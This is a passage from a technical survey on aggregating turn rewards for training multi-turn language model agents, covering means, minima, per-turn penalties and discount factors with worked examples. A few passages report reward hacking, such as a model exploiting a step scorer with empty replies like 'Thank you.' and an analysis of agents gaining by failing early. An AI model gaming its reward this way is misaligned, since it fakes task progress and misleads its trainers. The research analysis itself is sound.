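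Dividing by the turn cap instead of the number of turns used only rescales the sum. With a cap of 16, the travel conversation scores 2.1 / 16 = 0.131, with or without the irrelevant question. Every episode has the same divisor, so the ranking and the GRPO advantages are the same as with the sum, and they still depend on where the zero point of the rewards is set.

### Reward per turn over many episodes

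Average-reward reinforcement learning has a different objective, despite the similar name. The agent maximizes its long-run reward per turn on a task that continues indefinitely, so finishing one piece of work early leaves more time for the next. When an agent maximizes the mean within a single episode, unused turns simply don't count toward the divisor.

Suppose an agent handles a queue of identical tasks. Each task needs two unrewarded set-up turns, such as reading files, and then offers the six rewards from the earlier example.

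| Stop after rewarded turn | Turns including set-up | Sum | Reward per turn | Sum less 0.46 for every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.3 | **0.46** | **0.00** |
| 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 7 | 3.0 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

The average reward per turn peaks at 0.46 after the third rewarded turn. With 120 turns available, an agent that stops each task there completes 24 tasks and earns a total reward of 55.2. If it stops after one rewarded turn, it completes 40 tasks but earns only 36, and if it stays for all six, it completes 15 and earns 48.

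A per-turn penalty of 0.46 leads to the same stopping point. This is because 0.46 is ρ, the highest achievable rate of reward per turn. Subtracting ρ for every turn leaves a total of zero at the best stopping point and less than zero at all others. The agent stops after the third reward because the next one is 0.4, which is less than the penalty.

Biologists know this rule as the marginal value theorem, which Charnov published in 1976. A foraging animal eats from a patch of food that slowly runs out, and must travel to reach another. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) writes the rate of gain as

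R(t) = g(t) / (t_b + t),

where g(t) is the food gained after time t in the patch and t_b is the travel time between patches. Differentiating shows that R rises as long as g′(t), the current rate of gain, is greater than R. The animal should therefore leave when the patch's current rate has fallen to the overall average, which includes travel. The set-up turns play the part of the travel time. If the tasks needed ten of them instead of two, the best rate would be 0.20, and the agent should stay for five or six rewarded turns.

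With no set-up turns, an agent serving a queue should leave after the first reward, which also maximizes the within-episode mean, because another reward of 0.9 is available immediately. When a user has only a single request, no new request follows to replace the rewards lost by leaving. Similarly, an agent that could give a one-turn answer worth 0.5, without set-up, should prefer it in a long queue, where 120 turns would earn 60 instead of 55.2. For a single user, it would give up 1.8 of the 2.3 that three rewarded turns provide.

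The theorem also assumes that the animal already knows the average rate of its environment, as *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) points out. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) estimates the rate from each trained agent's average reward per step, then compares the agent's leaving times with the theorem's prediction. Training a language model agent on the long-run rate would also require estimating that rate, which keeps changing as the agent's behaviour changes.

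### Averages over several episodes

A designer can average rewards over episodes or over turns. Suppose one episode lasts one turn and earns 1, while another lasts nine turns and earns 0.9 in total. Their mean rewards per turn are 1 and 0.1. Averaging these two means gives 0.55 and weights each episode equally. Dividing the total reward by the total number of turns gives 1.9 / 10 = 0.19 and weights each turn equally. For an agent working through a queue of tasks, this second calculation gives the long-run average reward per turn.

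The two averages also encourage different behaviour. If the agent adds a turn worth 0.5 to the short episode, the average of the two episode means falls from 0.55 to 0.425, but the overall reward per turn rises from 0.19 to 0.22. Adding the same turn to the long episode raises both. A turn added to any episode raises the overall reward per turn if it earns more than the current overall figure, but it raises the average of the episode means only if it earns more than the mean of its own episode.

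*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the size of the gap for groups in which each episode earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Let q be the share of successful episodes and Δ the average number of turns in failed episodes divided by that in successful ones. The average over episodes is q. If every turn counts separately with its episode's reward, the average is

q / (q + (1 − q)Δ).

If half of the episodes succeed and failures take Δ = 4 times as many turns as successes, the average reward is 0.5 over episodes and 0.2 over turns. The choice of average changes the training update. Standardizing over turns instead of episodes multiplies the advantage of a success by √Δ and divides that of a failure by √Δ, so here the advantages change from +1 and −1 to +2 and −0.5.

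### Language model agents trained on a mean

A few recent systems train on the mean reward over turns. The clearest example is the tool-using agent of Zhang and colleagues, whose episode score is the average of its checklist scores. Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 18.59 to 26.76 on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and from 56.19 to 68.20 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use. Further supervised training on the same conversations improved neither score, so the gains come from the reinforcement learning rather than the extra data.

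This design can give an agent a higher reward for failing early than for continuing. The user's messages come from a recorded conversation, so the agent cannot prolong it, but failing a required checklist item ends the episode. The formula divides by the number of turns in the agent's own episode. Suppose the agent scores 1 in each of two turns and then fails a required item with a weight of 0.2, as in Zhang and colleagues' example. Its rewards are 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.93. If it had passed the item and then scored 0.7 in each of two harder turns, its mean would be only 0.88. Summing the rewards would favor the longer episode, 4.4 to 2.8, and dividing by the length of the recorded conversation would also favor it. Zhang and colleagues don't report that their agent learned to fail on purpose, and their experiments vary how they distribute the reward among steps rather than how they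 combine it.

Others add the mean to a score for the whole episode. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate a computer through its screen. A judge model gives the episode a score and sorts every step into one of nine classes, each with its own step score. The episode's reward is then

score of the whole episode + 2 × mean step score.

With averaging, a longer episode earns nothing extra for its length, and an agent that quits after a good first step still loses reward if the judge marks the task as unfinished. In tests on presentation software with one seven-billion-parameter model, adding the step term raised the success rate from 33.62% to 38.84%. Results varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a five-point difference between two runs is suggestive but not conclusive. The tests also compared training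 with and without step judgements, so they don't show whether averaging those judgements works better than adding them.

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a language model to play the user. It represents each dialogue by the mean of its turn rewards and computes the group's average from those means, so a long dialogue doesn't count more than a short one. Each turn gets its own advantage, which is positive if the turn's reward is above the group average. The mean of a dialogue's turn advantages is the dialogue's own advantage.

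There is very little direct evidence on averaging. No one appears to have published a comparison of episode lengths for the same agent trained once on the sum of its turn rewards and once on the mean. The arithmetic implies that averaging makes agents quit after a good opening or skip clarifying questions, but nobody seems to have documented these effects in a trained language model agent.

### Comparing recorded episodes of unequal length

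Researchers have tested averaging more directly in preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of recorded outputs, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model because it computes an output's reward from how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a reference model is. The reference model is normally a copy from before training. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extended DPO to whole episodes with a method called DMPO.

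In their derivation, every turn reward contains the same unknown constant. If the better episode has three turns and the worse one eight, an undiscounted sum leaves five copies of the constant in the comparison. DMPO removes them by dividing the discounted sum by the total weight of its turns:

(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T),

where T is the number of turns. This is a weighted mean, which approaches the ordinary mean as γ approaches 1. Each episode now contains exactly one copy of the constant, so the copies cancel. DMPO therefore relies on the property that makes the mean attractive in the first place, its indifference to the zero point.

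The resulting objective gives more weight to early actions, because they affect the probability of reaching every later turn. With γ close to 1, the four actions of a four-turn episode have weights of about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These add up to 2.5, compared with 5.5 for a ten-turn episode, so long episodes still have more total weight than short ones.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO with two seven-billion-parameter models on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. When the worse episodes contained repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons. The gains were small, for example from 0.641 to 0.666 in shopping. DPO scored higher in the other two comparisons, both on household tasks of the kind seen in training. With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks against 0.685 for ETO, a method that repeatedly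 collects new episodes and trains on them with DPO.

The most relevant experiment grouped the worse episodes by length. As these episodes got longer, the DPO model's performance fell rapidly, while the DMPO model's held up. Shi and colleagues credit the length normalization, but DMPO's heavier weighting of early turns could also have helped by reducing the influence of long, noisy endings. The experiment cannot show whether averaging makes an agent stop early, because the recorded episodes have fixed lengths.

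Averaging over the tokens of a single response has had mixed results. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the mean in DPO so that differences in length don't create differences in reward. But *SimPO* (2024) found that dividing by length significantly improved DPO in only one setting, where the training data had a strong length bias. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), dividing by length significantly worsened results on two benchmarks. It also weakened the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may explain part of the decline.

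### Scoring an episode by its worst step

Using the minimum step score also keeps the score from growing with length. Researchers who use a step scorer to pick the best of many finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues chose the minimum so that training would pursue the same goal.

They implement it as a sum of transformed rewards. Each step's reward rᵢ becomes

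rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / τ),

where τ is a small positive number, 0.1 in their experiments. The lower a reward, the larger its weight. As τ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward and all others drop to zero, so adding up the transformed rewards gives the minimum.

The minimum creates a stronger incentive to stop than the mean does, because an extra turn can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the six-reward example, the minimum is highest after turn 1, and one unrewarded clarifying question would reduce it to zero. The minimum suits a mathematical proof, where one false step invalidates the rest, better than a conversation in which the agent can correct a mistake.

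In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps, and the model reached 49.3 using step scores alone. Adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems raised this to 53.3. Without those checks, the model still learned to exploit the scorer at around step 270. It wrote empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", which scored well because the scorer rated each step without information about whether another would follow.

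In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an average used in the baseline, rather than in the score, biased the model towards answers with fewer steps. For each step of an answer, they subtracted the average step reward of the other answers in the group. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.3, a three-step answer loses 0.3 and keeps nothing, while a one-step answer loses 0.1 and keeps 0.2. Because the subtraction penalised each additional step, the model learned to write its whole solution as a single, extremely long step. Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one computed per token, and divided by the fixed maximum length instead of each answer's own length.

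## Charging for each turn or discounting later rewards

When turn rewards are averaged, the penalty for an extra turn depends on how well the episode has gone so far. A designer can instead set the penalty directly, because every turn takes the user's time and computing power, and a score that ignores these will favour agents that waste them. The two standard methods are a fixed penalty c per turn and a discount factor γ.

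A fixed penalty per turn gives a more sensible incentive to ask useful questions than averaging does. In the earlier example, where a clarifying question raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q, averaging favoured asking only if q was more than twice p. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, asking raises the expected return whenever q is more than five percentage points above p, whether p is 30% or 90%.

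### Dialogue systems that lose a point per turn

Before language model agents existed, researchers used per-turn penalties in task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a user with a specific goal such as finding a restaurant. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) tested several learning methods on simulated users who wanted a restaurant or a laptop. Each dialogue earned 20 points if the system met the user's goal and 0 if not, minus one point per turn, and could last at most 25 turns.

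| Dialogue | Score |
|---|---|
| Success at turn 5 | 15 |
| Giving up at turn 3 | −3 |
| Success at turn 25 | −5 |
| Failure at turn 25 | −25 |

Giving up at turn 3 scores higher than succeeding at turn 25. The charges for turns already used are the same whether the system continues or stops, so a system with probability p of success and N more turns expected gains by continuing when 20p > N. It should therefore continue only if its chance of success is above 25% when it expects five more turns, or above 50% when it expects ten.

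Giving up can be the right choice, since a user with a hopeless request is better off learning this at turn 3 than at turn 25. Giving up becomes a problem if the penalty per turn exceeds what the user's time is worth, or if the system has not yet learned to do the task. With a 10% chance of success and ten turns per attempt, an untrained system averages 2 − 10 = −8, while ending the dialogue after one turn scores −1. A system that learns to end every dialogue immediately gets no more practice at succeeding.

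Casanueva and colleagues' scoring creates this incentive, but their results don't show systems acting on it. One method, A2C, succeeded in only 34.9% of laptop dialogues and averaged a score of −3.0, worse than if it had ended every dialogue after one turn. The average score is 20 times the success rate minus the average length, so these dialogues lasted about ten turns on average. A2C had therefore not learned to quit immediately, even though saying goodbye was one of its actions.

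The per-turn penalty affected how the methods ranked. Across all 18 tasks, the eNAC method succeeded in 77.2% of dialogues and DQN in 72.9%, but DQN had the slightly higher average score, 6.8 against 6.7. DQN's dialogues were about one turn shorter, and under the formula, removing one turn raises the score as much as adding five percentage points of success.

### A cost for each question

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, apply a per-turn cost to language models that ask users for missing information. They took real queries to a commercial assistant and removed details, so that a request to summarize an article in five bullet points with a focus on the economy might become "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing detail only when the model asks about it. A conversation with L questions scores

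F₁ − λL,

where λ is the cost per question and F₁, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the final answer covers the full request. It falls if the answer omits details or makes unsupported assumptions. A question is worth asking if it raises the expected F₁ by more than λ.

Training compares alternative questions at the same point in a conversation. Each takes one turn, so the penalty for that turn cancels out of the comparison. The penalty still matters because some questions leave more to ask later, and because a question that reveals nothing has λ deducted from the average prospects at that point. The model also receives a bonus for each detail a question reveals, up to a limit.

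After training, a 27-billion-parameter model asked a question on 88.4% of queries with an unclear goal and 91.2% of queries that also lacked details, up from 1.6% and 2.0%. It asked one on only 5.2% of complete queries, whereas the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions asked one on 42.8%. A penalty for each question therefore doesn't have to stop a model from asking.

The cost's contribution is less clear. Imitating the highest-scoring conversations produced similar behaviour (82.0%, 85.6% and 6.4%), and the ablation that removes the cost also removes the whole estimate of a question's later value. Zhang, Bao and colleagues warn that the reward settings control how often the model asks questions, and that designers should adjust them to the application.

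### How discounting prices delay

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 from the first turn if it arrives at turn 4, and 0.9⁹ = 0.387 if it arrives at turn 10. Each turn of delay reduces the value of later rewards by a fraction 1 − γ, so the loss grows with the size of those rewards. A fixed penalty per turn subtracts the same amount whether the agent is about to earn 1 or 100.

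The two methods also treat failure differently. A reward of zero remains zero however late it arrives, so discounting never makes giving up better than trying. If the dialogue system has a 5% chance of earning 20 in ten turns' time, continuing is worth 0.05 × 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 under discounting alone, while subtracting 1 per turn instead makes it worth 0.05 × 20 − 10 = −9. But discounting also gives the agent no incentive to end a hopeless conversation. If failure carries a penalty, discounting encourages stalling, since a penalty of −1 counts as −0.729 at turn 4 but only −0.387 at turn 10.

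The exact relation between the two follows from a formula in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, who train a model to predict how much of a response is still to come. They assign a cost of 1 − γ to every token and discount these costs. Over L tokens the costs add up to

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹) = 1 − γᴸ.

Subtracting this charge from a success worth 1 leaves γᴸ, the value the success would have if discounted by L tokens. A failure scores −(1 − γᴸ) with the charge but 0 with discounting. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, in 4 turns, but one fails after 2 turns and the other after 20. Discounting gives them the same score, while a per-turn charge favours the one that fails sooner, as most users would.

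As in the six-reward example, discounting doesn't remove the incentive to prolong an episode with positive turn rewards. If every turn earns r, the discounted sum over n turns is

r(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

which always rises with n. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 6.51 after ten turns and 8.78 after twenty, and it approaches 10. A reward for finishing changes this, because each extra turn delays it. If the agent can finish now for a reward of B, or waste a turn that earns r and then finish, wasting the turn pays when r + γB > B, that is, when

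r > (1 − γ)B.

In the Sokoban puzzle, a wasted turn could earn 0.2, and the turn that solved the puzzle could earn a little over 11. A discount factor of 0.98 is therefore low enough that wasting a turn before solving the puzzle reduces the total discounted reward.

### When a slower, more reliable approach loses

Suppose a fast approach succeeds with probability p, and a slower one succeeds with probability q but takes d more turns. Discounting multiplies the slower approach's reward by an extra γᵈ, so it has the higher score only if

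q / p > 1 / γᵈ.

With γ = 0.95 and ten extra turns, the right-hand side is 1 / 0.599 = 1.67. An approach that takes ten extra turns to raise the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore has a lower expected discounted reward than the faster one, since 0.8 / 0.5 is only 1.6. If the faster approach succeeds 60% of the time, even a slower approach that always succeeds has a lower expected discounted reward. The table gives the required ratio for other cases.

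| Extra turns | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 8.23 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.02 |

With a fixed penalty c per turn, the slower approach scores higher if q − p > cd, so the success rates must differ by a minimum amount instead of a minimum ratio. If c is 0.02, ten extra turns must raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. On a hard task where they raise it from 10% to 25%, the slower approach scores higher with a discount factor of 0.95 but not with the fixed penalty. On an easier task where they raise it from 70% to 95%, it scores higher with the fixed penalty but not with the discount.

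Both methods can thus give a lower score to an approach that succeeds more often. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the user would give up for the extra reliability. If the user doesn't mind waiting, any discount factor noticeably below 1 ranks approaches incorrectly in some tasks.

### A number-guessing game

Discounting works best when the fastest approach is also the most reliable. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language model agents, gives the example of a game in which the agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each wrong guess whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range each time.

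They trained a small language model with several discount factors. Lower factors led to fewer turns, with the average approaching log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6, which they give as the optimum. (This is the number of times a range of 50 must be halved to reach a single number. Perfect binary search averages 4.86 guesses, because some guesses hit the number early, and never needs more than six.) In one sample game, the agent trained with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then concluded that the number was 22. In the other, the agent trained with γ = 0.999 used all ten guesses without finding the number, and its last guess repeated an earlier one.

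Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of an incentive to win early. A win on the tenth guess keeps 99.1% of its value at γ = 0.999, compared with 38.7% at γ = 0.9. This explains why an agent might search slowly, but not why it would lose, since running out of guesses forfeits the final reward under any discount factor. Discounting probably also helped by making learning easier. If most winning games earn almost the same score, the training signal barely differs between a lucky game and a well-played one.

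They also argue that GRPO doesn't fit discounting, because when it treats the whole interaction as a single action with a single score, it effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. Researchers who use GRPO this way have to tune the turn cap instead. For each turn, their own method computes the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onward, then standardizes these sums over all turns in the training batch.

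The argument is too strong for episode scores. GRPO accepts any number as the score, so a designer can discount the rewards before they reach GRPO, as Qian and colleagues did. The argument is correct about credit within an episode, because standard GRPO cannot credit each turn with its own discounted sum.

### Shorter episodes and lower accuracy

Discounting can do considerable damage on longer tasks. The experiments in *ProCredit* used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, automatic checks measure what fraction of the task is complete. The turn reward is half the change in that fraction, and completing the task earns a further 1. Episodes can last up to 50 turns.

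The training update adds together two advantages. The first compares the total scores of whole episodes, without discounting. The second compares individual turns by the discounted rewards from that turn onward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first turn of an 8-turn success gets credit for 0.95⁷ = 0.70 of the final reward, and the first turn of a 16-turn success for only 0.46.

Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the completion rate on the normal test set from 71.5% to 68.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 78.7% to 65.1% for a 35-billion-parameter model. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The drop for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other two drops are clearly larger. The next table splits the tasks by difficulty for the two smaller models.

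| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

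According to *ProCredit*, discounting removes steps that medium and hard tasks need, while easy tasks have few steps to lose. This explanation fits the smaller model's results well, but the larger model also lost 6.6 percentage points on easy tasks.

The training data support the first part of the explanation. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest episode had the highest average turn credit in 92% to 94% of cases with γ = 0.95. Recalculating the credit for the same episodes with γ = 1 reduced this to between 5% and 16%. Another experiment applied discounting only to these all-success groups. The four-billion-parameter model was unaffected, at 71.7%, but the nine-billion-parameter model fell to 73.6%, about halfway to its result with full discounting. For the larger model, the pressure to shorten episodes on tasks it could already do seems to have carried over to harder tasks.

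Some of the loss may instead come from comparing turns at different positions. The turn-level advantage subtracts the average over all turns in the group, and with γ = 0.95 early turns have lower sums than late ones. Suppose every episode in a group succeeds in ten turns and earns only a final reward of 1. The sums rise from 0.63 at the first turn to 1 at the last, with an average of 0.80, so the first five turns have a negative advantage. Training makes them less likely, even though all the episodes are the same length and the early turns are as necessary as the last. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of discounting the episode score.

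### Discount factors close to 1

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about discounting. They study models that reason at length before giving a single answer, so each time step is a token rather than a turn. They prove that with a discount factor sufficiently close to 1, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful responses.

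The proof assumes that the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that a checker decides this without error, and that responses have a maximum length H. It also assumes a finite set of policies to choose from. Let p be a policy's success rate, L the average length of its successful responses, and ε = 1 − γ. The expected discounted reward is then approximately

p × (1 − ε(L − 1)),

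with an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε². As ε shrinks, any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in L, so length decides only between policies that are equally accurate.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the task. In one of their examples, a quick policy either reaches the goal in two steps or fails, while a reliable one always reaches it, in three steps or occasionally four. If the quick policy succeeds 90% of the time and the reliable one needs the fourth step 10% of the time, the reliable policy is better only for discount factors above about 0.91.

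In training, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning, and use the result as the score in GRPO. They don't discount the reward for correct formatting, and tokens in the final answer don't add to the discount. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5–1%. The model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers to save tokens.

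| Model and test | Accuracy, no discounting | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, no discounting | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Two larger models also gave shorter responses on four harder tests. Their accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on one test and fell by about one point or less on another.

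How they chose the discount factor helps explain the stable accuracy. They tried several factors, kept those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results are from separate test problems, so they show that a suitable factor exists, but not that a factor chosen without such a search would preserve accuracy. In another experiment, smaller factors could reduce accuracy.

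A length penalty can reduce accuracy in this kind of reasoning too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared a publicly released model trained with a length penalty to the model it started from, using the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Average length fell from 6,595 tokens to 5,599, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 51.3%.

These findings don't contradict the theorem, and neither do the AppWorld results. At γ = 0.95 with a cap of 50 turns, the theorem's error bound is ½ × 49 × 48 × 0.05² = 2.94, which is too large to constrain a quantity between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.999 it is about 0.001. The AppWorld experiments compared only 0.95 and 1, so they don't show whether a factor such as 0.995 would have shortened episodes without the loss. With that factor, ten extra turns would need to raise the success rate by only about 5% (relative) to offset the discounting.

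### Why a small cost is not small under GRPO

A small per-turn penalty or a discount factor near 1 makes success count for more than finishing quickly in the expected score, but not necessarily in GRPO's advantages, which don't depend on the scale of the scores.

Suppose every episode in a group succeeds and earns 1, and episode i takes nᵢ turns. Its score is 1 − cnᵢ. Let n̄ be the average number of turns in the group and s their standard deviation. The average score is then 1 − cn̄ and the standard deviation of the scores is cs, so the advantage is

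Aᵢ = (1 − cnᵢ − 1 + cn̄) / cs = (n̄ − nᵢ) / s.

The cost c has cancelled out. For episodes of 4, 6, 8 and 10 turns, n̄ is 7 and s is 2.236.

| Turns | Score, c = 0.001 | Advantage | Score, c = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.996 | +1.34 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| 6 | 0.994 | +0.45 | 0.4 | +0.45 |
| 8 | 0.992 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 0.990 | −1.34 | 0.0 | −1.34 |

A penalty a hundred times smaller produces the same update. The tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator weakens the effect only when cs is about that small. Discounting behaves nearly the same way. With γ = 0.9, the four advantages are +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.24, and with γ = 0.999 they are almost identical to those in the table.

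In a group with both successes and failures, a small penalty per turn has little effect on the advantages. If the episodes of 4 and 10 turns succeed and the other two fail, a penalty of 0.001 per turn gives the successes advantages of +1.006 and +0.994. The gap between the shortest and longest episode is 0.012, compared with 2.68 when all four succeed. The penalty therefore favors short episodes most strongly on tasks the agent already solves reliably, and this affects more groups as the agent improves.

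This can lead an agent to give up accuracy even when the turn penalty is too small to justify it. Suppose a careful approach always succeeds, while a quick one saves two turns but fails 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.001 per turn, the quick approach saves 0.002 but loses 0.05 in expected reward, so its expected score is 0.048 lower. Now suppose a group contains four episodes of each kind. In 81% of such groups nothing fails, and every quick episode has an advantage of +1 and every careful one −1. In the remaining groups the failures count against the quick approach, but its advantage averaged over all groups is still about 1.5 higher than the careful approach's. With groups of this makeup, the update favours the quick approach until it fails about a quarter of the time.

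The theorem about discount factors close to 1 describes which policy has the highest expected score. It doesn't describe where standardized updates lead, so it doesn't cover this effect. However, Ayoub and colleagues observed that a model trained with discounting can collapse if it changes too fast, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. They limited this with a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model.

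Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the per-turn penalty at its original scale. With c = 0.001, the advantages of the four successful episodes are +0.003, +0.001, −0.001 and −0.003. In the groups of eight, the average advantage is 0.048 higher for the careful approach, the same as the difference in expected score.

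## Rewards designed to ignore length

A designer who cannot determine what a turn is worth may prefer to remove length from the score. The three main ways to attempt this are scoring only the final outcome, rewarding changes in a measure of progress instead of its level, and training the agent to have no preference between episodes of different lengths.

### Scoring only the outcome

If an agent receives 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, a success in 3 turns and a success in 50 turns both score 1. Extra turns don't raise or lower the reward by themselves, so the agent has no incentive to pad and can ask any question that makes success more likely.

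But the agent then gets no extra reward for being brief. It also gets no feedback during the episode, only a single reward for up to 50 decisions.

This is especially a problem early in training, when successes are rare. For *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained agents on text adventures, simulated household tasks and software repairs. Before training, their smallest model won 1% of the text adventures with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest. At that rate, 92% of GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from those groups if it were rewarded only for the outcome.

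Wang and Ammanabrolu also varied how often the agent received a reward within an episode. Rewarding individual turns sped up training compared with sparser rewards, but performance and stability depended heavily on the training algorithm. They conclude that dense rewards need tuning for each algorithm. This supports adding turn rewards when learning is too slow, but it doesn't show that they always produce a better agent. With turn rewards, the designer also has to choose an aggregation rule again. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's formulation, the agent maximizes a discounted sum, so the zero point of any added reward matters again.

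### The turn cap as a hidden cost

Even when only the outcome counts, turns are not free if there is a turn cap, because an agent that reaches the cap without finishing fails. Suppose each turn has a 20% chance of solving the task, independently of the others. With H turns left, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8ᴴ. Wasting one of them lowers it by

0.2 × 0.8ᴴ⁻¹,

which is the chance that the agent would have succeeded exactly on the last permitted turn.

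| Turns left | Chance of success | Loss from wasting one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.160 |

A cap on turns acts as a per-turn penalty that is almost zero at the start of an episode and rises as the cap approaches, whereas a fixed per-turn penalty stays the same throughout. A designer who chooses a cap to save computing power therefore also penalizes turns, most heavily on hard tasks, where the agent is most likely to need the last few.

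To measure how much the cap matters, Wang and Ammanabrolu trained the same small model with four different caps, using text adventures that take at least four steps to solve.

| Maximum steps | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 9% | 73% |
| 12 | 15% | 80% |
| 16 | 17% | 88% |

The paper describes performance as saturating beyond eight steps, twice the length of the shortest solution, but it rose by another 15 percentage points between 8 and 16 steps. Some of this gain requires no learning, because the untrained model also won more often when it had more steps.

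The cap on tool calls mattered more for software repairs. Training left the success rate at 3% with at most 10 calls, but the trained model reached 18% with 25 calls and 22% with 40. Wang and Ammanabrolu also doubled the permitted text length, from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, between the lowest and highest caps, so the extra calls may not explain the whole improvement.

### Rewarding changes instead of levels

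A designer who wants to guide the agent during an episode can reward progress at each turn. The total then depends on whether each reward measures all the progress so far or only the progress made in that turn.

Suppose an agent is trying to work out which of two types of user it is talking to. A classifier reads the conversation and gives the correct type a probability of 0.5 before the first turn, then 0.7, 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 after turns one to five.

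| After turn | Probability | Sum of levels | Sum of levels above 0.5 | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.35 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 0.40 |

The agent learns nothing new after turn 3, but the sum of levels still grows by 0.9 per turn. Measuring each level from 0.5, the accuracy of a random guess, only reduces the growth to 0.4 per turn. The sum of changes stays at 0.4 because it counts each gain only once.

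Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is the general form of this idea. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number that measures how promising a situation is. Let Φₜ be the potential after turn t and Φ₀ the potential at the start. At each turn the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

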